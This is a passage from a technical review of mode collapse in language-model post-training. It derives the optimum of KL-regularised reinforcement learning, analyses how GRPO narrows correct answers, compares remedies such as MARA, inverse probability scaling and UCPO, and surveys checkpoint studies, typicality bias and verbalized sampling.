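$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which the model can't change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so log loss is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution of the data, including rare cases. However, the model can preserve only the variety in the training examples.

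Reinforcement learning instead maximises the average reward of the model's own outputs. Suppose that 70% of writers compare time to a river and 30% to a thief. A model that knows only these two metaphors would score as follows:

| Model's probability of a river | Average log loss | Average reward if both metaphors earn 1 | Average reward if the river earns 1 and the thief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.95 |
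| 0.7 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model's training data contains two metaphors, one about a river and one about a thief. Log loss grows without limit as the model's probability of writing about the thief approaches zero. If both metaphors earn the same reward, the average reward is the same for every mix of the two. If the river earns even slightly more, the average reward is highest when the model always writes about the river.

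Squared error, which many recommenders use to predict ratings, instead rewards predicting the average rating. If half the listeners rate a song 1 and half rate it 5, the best single prediction is 3, a rating that nobody gave. Its average squared error is 4, against 8 for predicting either 1 or 5. A system that ranks songs by predicted rating will place this song below one that everybody rates 3.2. This narrowing occurs because the model must predict a single number; if it may give a probability for each rating, squared error on those probabilities is also lowest when they match the data.

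### Generative adversarial networks and sampling temperature

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), researchers first observed mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and a generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A generator of handwritten digits can score well for a while by drawing only convincing 3s, because its score depends on the images it makes and not on the ones it leaves out. In the idealised version of the original GAN, where the discriminator is perfect at every step, the optimal generator still matches the whole distribution of the data. Actual training alternates between small steps for each part and may never reach that optimum, so an objective with a varied optimum does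 not guarantee varied output.

Lowering the temperature setting can also narrow output, without any training. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two options, and a temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power. Three options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an effective number of 2.5 at temperature 1, 1.8 at 0.5 and 1.1 at 0.2. Comparing two models' diversity can therefore mislead if the researchers sampled them at different temperatures.

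### The optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning

If developers maximised reward alone, the model could drift towards any text that happens to score highly, including nonsense that exploits flaws in a reward model. The penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{ref}$ limits this drift. For a model that gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

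where $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof along these lines:

1. Define a candidate $\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.
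2. Solve this for the reward: $R(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$.
3. Substitute it into the objective. The terms with $\pi_{ref}$ cancel, which leaves $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.
4. The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the one and only optimum.

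*Advantage Matching* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the reference model gives every answer the same probability. In that case, $\beta$ works exactly like a sampling temperature applied to the rewards.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare any two answers. $Z$ cancels, so the odds between answers $a$ and $b$ are

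$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9:

| $\beta$ | Odds in favour of the answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two good poems, which may be just noise in the reward model, is enough to virtually eliminate the lower-scoring one. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A reported value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

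When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do under RLVR, the exponential is 1 and the odds between them are the same as in the reference model. For example, a reference model might solve a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 0.5% of the time, and get it wrong otherwise, so the odds between the two methods are 60 to 1. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy is almost always right and uses algebra 98.4% of the time and geometry 1.6%. Geometry is about three times as common as before, but the odds are still 60 to 1, as they would be for any positive $\beta$.

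Two papers draw opposite conclusions about mode collapse from the formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL or entropy term prevents it, because every answer keeps a probability above zero. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same multiplication by reference probabilities as a cause of collapse, because rare correct answers stay rare. Both derivations are right, since an answer can have a probability above zero and still be too rare to show up in practice. An answer with odds of 22,000 to 1 against it would probably not appear in a thousand samples.

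If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which difference matters more. The two answers are equally likely at the optimum when the reward gap equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the reference odds. At odds of 60 to 1, the rarer answer needs a reward 0.41 higher to be equally likely when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.041 higher when $\beta$ is 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two groups of good answers, where the rarer group had a reward of 1 and the more common group had a reward of 0.75. The formula predicted that the favored group would switch at a $\beta$ of 0.132, and the trained model switched from the more common group to the rarer one between 0.15 and 0.10.

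### Why RLVR is indifferent among correct answers

Some developers drop the KL penalty when they train models to reason. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the objective is then simply the total probability of a correct answer:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)$$

That total stays the same however it is split among the correct answers. Consequently, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show as a theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any model that gives only correct answers is a stationary point, meaning the objective offers no direction in which to improve. A model that always uses algebra, one that uses algebra and geometry equally often, and every mixture in between all have $J = 1$, the maximum.

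The update rule leads to the same conclusion. Let each answer have an adjustable score $z_y$, and let its probability be $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers, which is the softmax function. Small steps in the direction that raises average reward fastest change the scores at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - J\bigr)$$

When only correct answers have any probability, each of them has $R(y) = J = 1$, so the bracket is zero. Every wrong answer has $\pi(y) = 0$. As a result, no score changes, however the probability is split among the correct answers.

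Even an extremely weak KL penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ falls towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its correct answers unchanged. Of all the models that are always right, the filtered model is closest to the base model. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the tie returns. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that gradient ascent finds the best option, but the proof has to be adapted when several options tie for best. The adapted proof tracks only the sum of their probabilities, so it leaves open how probability is divided among them.

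### How gradient ascent widens a lead

A model in training doesn't start at a stationary point. It has to travel there from a state in which it still makes mistakes, and its route determines the final split. For two correct answers $a$ and $b$, the update rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \bigl(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\bigr)\,(1-J)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is the more likely answer and the model still makes mistakes. Both answers earn the same reward, but the model produces $a$ more often, so training reinforces it more often and its lead grows until the model makes no mistakes.

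With three possible outputs, one can solve the equations exactly. Let algebra start at 30%, geometry at 10% and a single wrong answer at 60%:

| Share of correct answers | Algebra | Geometry | Odds of algebra to geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4.0% | 24 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 to 1 |

The filtered model would keep the odds at 3 to 1 throughout. Much of the narrowing here happens late in training, as the model eliminates its last mistakes, so how much variety remains depends partly on when developers stop.

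The most widely used RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each one by how far its reward exceeds the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When 99% of answers are correct, the division raises a correct answer's score from 0.01 to about 0.10. In the three-output example, the distribution therefore narrows faster but follows the same path.

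Sampling in groups also adds randomness. If two methods are equally likely, a group of eight answers will usually contain more of one than of the other, and the update favours the more common one. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a small softmax model with three correct outputs and equal starting probabilities, and the model concentrated on an arbitrary one of them. They compare the process to Pólya's urn. It is closer to the squared version of the urn, in which one colour takes over, because an answer's growth rate rises with its share.

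Once a correct answer is rare, it may stop appearing in the samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, its probability tends to fall as the scores of other correct answers rise. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible. This is slightly too strong, because sampling the rare answer still raises its probability, though this happens very infrequently as the answer becomes rarer.

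Training runs on actual language models fit this account better than they fit the formula for the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under ordinary KL-regularised training at various values of $\beta$, all but one run ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds in every run, so the runs that settled on 2 suggest that chance during training determined the answer.

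Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test on a grid where 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, and both outcomes earned the same reward. The policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training but ended with nearly 100% of its probability on the first. Spreading probability evenly over the paths would have given the first outcome 83%.

The same dependence on current probability can even delay convergence on the best answer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives an example with three options, in which a suboptimal option starts with a probability of 94%. When the best option started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, gradient ascent came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When those two starting values were swapped, it first moved towards a worse option and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

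Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or algorithm, but their equation does not support so broad a claim. Adding a KL or entropy term changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps some probability on every answer, though a weak term may not stop the loop in practice. The algorithm also matters. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) studies a method that learns to estimate future rewards alongside the policy. It finds that when the policy is linear in the features of each situation, the method tends towards the more varied of the optimal solutions.

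### Remedies that change the reward

If the trouble lies in the objective, a different objective should help. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which gives rare good answers a bonus that exactly offsets their low reference probability. Among the sampled answers whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds likeliest, called the anchor $z$. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

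$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\bigl(\ln \pi_{ref}(z) - \ln \pi_{ref}(y)\bigr)$$

Substituting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{ref}(y)$, so all answers above the threshold become equally likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the geometry solution with odds of 60 to 1 against it gets a bonus of 0.41.

On the task of writing 1 or 2, many MARA runs reached a nearly even split while still learning the required format. Results on open-ended questions were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, then counted how many meaningfully different answers the trained model gave. The count was 4.0 for both the base model and GRPO, and 4.1 or 4.6 for MARA, depending on the type of KL penalty. But on an embedding measure of diversity, the base model scored 0.220 and both versions of MARA scored below 0.2, no better than GRPO. In a drug design task, MARA found 6,834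 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but they covered fewer structurally different groups (59 compared with 67).

Inverse probability scaling, the proposal of Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. Suppose that a group contains eight correct answers, six by algebra and two by geometry. Each algebra answer then earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each geometry answer 1/0.25 = 4, so both methods earn 8 in total. With accurate probabilities, training comes to rest when every outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

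$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would appear 53% and 47% of the time. Outcomes with similar rewards thus get similar probabilities, but mediocre outcomes also keep some probability, which adds up when there are many of them. If a thousand poor outcomes earn 0.1 each and one excellent outcome earns 1, the excellent one gets only about 1% of the probability.

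The method did well on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues measured what share of the valid answers each trained model could find:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out possible causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures from a top view | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

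These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method because software can easily tell whether two answers are the same. Performance also did not rise or fall steadily with the number of answers the algorithm sampled at once. On the causal task, with one setting of a safeguard against extreme weights, the share was 17.6% for groups of 4, 43.9% for 16, 25.6% for 32 and 42.2% for 64.

Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, adds a penalty for uneven use of the correct answers. If $Z$ is the total probability of a correct answer, $q$ the model's distribution among correct answers and $u$ an even distribution over them, the objective is

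$$\ln Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

The only optimum of UCPO's objective is a model that is always right and uses all correct answers equally often. In practice, the algorithm keeps GRPO's total push on a group's correct answers but divides it differently among them. If one of two correct answers is three times as probable as the other, GRPO gives each half of the push, whereas UCPO with $\tau = 0.5$ gives 62.5% to the less probable one.

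Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on three models and five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The smallest model lost two points of single-try accuracy, and the other two lost almost nothing. Lochab and colleagues also measured variety among correct solutions by comparing the equations in them. On average, 21.5% of the expressions in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem, compared with 18.2% under GRPO.

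An ordinary entropy bonus brought that figure down to 15.4%. Lochab and colleagues argue that a sufficiently small entropy bonus also has as its optimum the model that is always correct and spreads probability evenly over the correct answers, but this is only approximately true. By the formula for $\pi^*$, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 makes each wrong answer 1/22,000 as likely as each correct one. Wrong answers vastly outnumber correct ones, so together they can still take a large share of the probability.

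MARA and UCPO both aim for equal probability, which is a debatable goal for text. A formula that works on whole strings will promote a clumsy paraphrase as readily as a new proof if both are rare and correct, even though another rewording of the same algebra adds little.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an online essay, suggests limiting how much a model can learn from any one reward. If "wedding" earns 1 and "party" 0.5, standard training raises the score of "wedding" indefinitely. The proposed rule compares each reward with the prediction for that word, so learning stops once the predictions are accurate, when the model chooses "wedding" about 62% of the time. In a toy experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the rule avoided collapse, but results varied between runs and the model seemed to drift towards choosing at random. A commenter objected that when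 one option is known to be far better, a system should nearly always choose it. The objection applies less to equally good answers, the case that MARA and UCPO address.

### When the objective itself requires collapse

The 2026 version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), attributes collapse under common settings to the objective, regardless of the algorithm. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows which settings this requires:

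| $\beta$ | Rewards of the good answers | Reference model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small compared with the reward gaps | Unequal | Roughly even | Nearly all probability on the highest reward |
| Large compared with the reward gaps | Unequal | Roughly even | Roughly even, with more wrong answers |
| Any positive value | Equal | Lopsided | Equally lopsided |
| Any positive value | Equal | Even | Even |
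| Zero | Equal | Any | Undetermined |

The first row is the only case in which the objective itself removes variety that the reference model had among good answers. If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer reach 99 to 1 at the optimum when the reward gap is 4.6 times $\beta$. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, a gap of 0.0046 is enough. Learned reward models rarely give two texts exactly the same score, and typicality bias, a preference among human raters for familiar wording, would create systematic gaps between equally good answers.

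In the third row, whether collapse has occurred depends on the baseline. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have a high probability, and odds of 60 to 1 fail that standard. But the correct answers are still as varied as the base model's. If a model's correct answers earn equal rewards and still become less varied than its base model's, the cause must be the training process or the limits of the model, not the KL-regularised optimum.

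Researchers also disagree about those limits. Log loss minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$ (forward KL), whereas KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$ (reverse KL). A model that covers only one of two equally common answers has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of 0.69. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates forward KL with covering every kind of answer and reverse KL with settling on one. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) both hold reverse KL partly responsible for the loss of diversity in RLVR. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match the target exactly, and that this match brings both divergences to zero.

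The reply holds only if the model can match the filtered model. To do so, it would have to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, and a model that could already do this would need no further training. Dymetman gives an example in which the model cannot match the target. Three correct answers have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the second candidate scores higher on the objective, because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for narrowness. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore move a limited model away from the filtered model, even though it brings the ideal optimum closer.

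Minimising forward KL towards the filtered model would heavily penalise a model for missing answers, but it requires samples from the filtered model, which are hard to obtain when the base model rarely succeeds. *Beyond Mode Collapse* avoids the need for those samples by drawing a batch of answers from the current model and using squared error to bring their relative probabilities closer to the target's.

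## Checkpoint experiments on instruction-tuned language models

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in training. A few developers publish a checkpoint from before post-training and one from after each stage of post-training. Researchers can give all of these checkpoints the same prompts and see at which stage the answers become less varied. They can't determine this from the formulas for the training objectives, which describe only where training would end if it reached its optimum.

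### Base models and their training data

Most checkpoint studies use the base model as their baseline, assuming that it has kept the variety of its training text. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested this assumption on three families of open models, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of passages from the training data and compared the next two to four tokens it wrote with those in the original.

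Few openings come with several real continuations to compare. Wu and Farnia therefore computed a Vendi score for the pairs of opening and continuation and divided it by the score for the openings alone. What remains is roughly the variety that the openings do not account for. With 20,000 passages, the results were:

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
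| Model, drawing from its full probabilities | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, always taking the likeliest token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Even when they sampled from their full probability distributions, the models scored 8% to 12% lower than their training data. The last row suggests that these percentages understate the gap. OLMo still scored 219 when it always chose the most likely token, even though it then wrote only one continuation per opening, the least variety possible. Much of the score must therefore come from differences between openings that the division did not remove. Measured from that minimum, OLMo with full sampling covered about two thirds of the distance to its training data, and the other two models covered about three quarters.

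The gap was smaller when the models were given more text. With openings of 32 tokens and continuations of 64, OLMo scored 564 and its data scored 585. Base models are thus slightly less varied than human text, so comparing a tuned model with its base model understates how far it falls short of the variety of human text.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Early studies looked for the loss of variety in RLHF. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change variety on instruction-following tasks, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Another study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs.

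The most detailed comparison so far is the one by Karouzos and colleagues. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested moral questions. Every checkpoint answered every prompt sixteen times at a temperature of 0.6. All of them descend from one base model, along three lines:

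- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from just two other models, and DPO and RLVR followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources and contained no written-out reasoning.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

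The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. However, the wording did not become more uniform. When the Think line wrote stories, a measure of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting only repeated phrases would have shown a large gain in diversity.

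RL-Zero kept its variety partly because training changed its models less. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on a single try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. When an automatic judge compared stories with the base model's, it chose Think's more than 97% of the time and RL-Zero's only about half the time.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct to their training data, and Think's two narrow data sources could well explain its steep drop. But the comparison is confounded because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, so Instruct's −38 in the table combines a fall of 62 points with a recovery of 24. This shows that SFT on broader data can make a narrow model more varied, but not how much variety a base model would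 lose if it were trained directly on that data.

A controlled experiment by Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, gives more direct evidence for the role of the data. They fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of the same size, about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote stories on fewer topics when its training stories covered fewer. The same happened when they varied the range of narrative personas.

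### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in embedding distance remained on the three mathematics tests, compared with 38% on one of the programming tests.

On school mathematics, about 8.5 of the base model's sixteen answers were correct, and these correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The tuned models got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. Larger samples tend to have higher Vendi scores, so this comparison probably understates how much less diverse the correct answers became.

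The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which a user samples many answers and takes the most common one. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. Algebra problems allowed a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and a Think model that had to answer without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

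Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found another harmless cause. Tuned models write longer answers, each covering information that the base model would have spread over several. If someone asked sixteen times how to save money, a base model might give one tip per answer, while a tuned model might list the same six tips every time. The embedding distance between answers would be much smaller for the tuned model, but a reader would learn more from a single answer. Combining information in this way and removing irrelevant answers together explain most of the drop in diversity that Lake and colleagues re-examined. The first explanation fits requests for advice better than requests for fiction, since a story can't contain several alternative plots.

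Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrows the models' output. They started each Think model's output with an empty block of reasoning, so the model went straight to the answer. Accuracy on the six tests with checkable answers fell by 8 to 32 points, but variety barely changed, except for a small rise in story writing. The models had learned to always reason first, so this setup was unfamiliar to them. The test shows that skipping the reasoning after training does not restore variety, but it doesn't show whether training on worked reasoning helped to remove it.

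### Narrowness that base models already contain

SFT might create the narrowness or only bring out a tendency the base model already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second view. They first measured two families of tuned models on 100 open-ended prompts and found that most sets of answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 straight after SFT. This is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers that expressed different ideas.

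Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more informative. They fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples plus 30 that demonstrated the format of a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). For four of the five, the tuned model still used one image clearly more often than any other, a preference that can only have come from pretraining.

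Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all. They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. However, in their follow-up, the model did use the sandwich image after the example was repeated five to seven times, which limits this claim. Commercial SFT sets contain millions of examples, many of which may repeat the same patterns.

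A base model's output can also become narrow without further training. When Fortier and colleagues asked base models to complete a plain sentence about time, the models compared it to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When the researchers put the words "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and the base version of Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, and a cheerful assistant is one of the more predictable kinds.

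The branching factor measures this predictability as the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. Post-training lowers it by a factor of two to five overall and by much more at the start of an answer, in some cases from 12 to 1.2. Beginning an answer with a stock opening such as "Sure" lowers it in base models too. The branching factor also tends to decline as any text gets longer, so part of the fall is unrelated to tuning.

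Chat templates may have a similar effect. A template is the fixed set of markers that software puts around a conversation to separate the user's words from the model's. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, fine-tuned models with several kinds of template and found that minimal formatting gave the most varied output. With full templates, answers to open-ended prompts stayed similar even at high temperatures. However, removing the markers can lower performance on tasks such as school mathematics, where performance depended on using the same format in training and in use.

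### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a cause that lies in the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If human raters do too, they will score a conventional answer above an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues model this typicality bias as a bonus proportional to the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model:

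$$R(y) = R_{true}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{ref}(y)$$

Here $R_{true}$ is the quality of the answer and $\alpha$ the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{true}(y)/\beta}$$

Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model thus raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is two, and odds of 4 to 1 between two equally good jokes become 16 to 1. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, the power is eleven, and the same 4 to 1 odds become about four million to one.

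Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. Within a pair, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with another.

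The test leaves some doubt about the cause because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear prose may also be more probable. The value 0.57 also cannot be used in the exponent above, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues followed one model through its training, the 70-billion-parameter open model Tulu 3, and asked it to continue poems. The embedding distance between its outputs, as a percentage, was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8 after direct preference optimization (DPO). Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, can't explain most of this narrowing, because the larger fall came during SFT, which uses no preference ratings. The bias remains a plausible reason for the fall during DPO, which roughly halved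 the remaining distance.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for five jokes and a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt. If the prompt requests one joke, that response is a stock joke, but if it requests a distribution, the response should resemble the spread of jokes in the pretraining data. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it gave were close to each state's frequency in a large text corpus.

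On the poem task, the method kept embedding distance at about 30 at every stage of Tulu 3's post-training, or roughly two thirds of the base model's level. Across several commercial models, it raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five at once with probabilities |
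|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five at once. The model then has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests. For poems and stories, the probabilities also seemed to help.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from verbalized sampling, which asks the model to give a probability with each answer. It compared this method with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers and the original verbalized sampling prompt, GPT-4o covered 78% of the valid answers, against 76% with the plain request. In a second version of the prompt, the plain request did better, by 93% to 87%. The smaller Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities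 in both versions. Asking for many answers at once is evidently useful, but the extra effect of asking for probabilities depends on the task, the model and the wording.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized sampling works because tuned models can describe variety that they do not produce. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this gap in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When they told it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

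Raising the temperature would not help. On some of these tasks, the odds in favour of the model's first choice exceeded a million to one. A temperature of about 17 would reduce such odds to 70 to 30, but the service allows a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues scored each method by its total variation distance from the target, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Eight ways of asking for a single draw, including step-by-step instructions for a sampling algorithm, had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. The algorithm failed because it needed a random number, which the model could not generate. Two ways of asking for the whole distribution had a distance of 0.03, but the prompts had already stated the target, so the model had to do little more than repeat it.

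A test with opinion surveys was harder because the model had to estimate the answers itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys of Americans and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different personas, which they defined by six facts such as age, income and party. The distance between the combined answers and the real ones was 0.46. Asking the model how the population would answer reduced the distance to 0.22.

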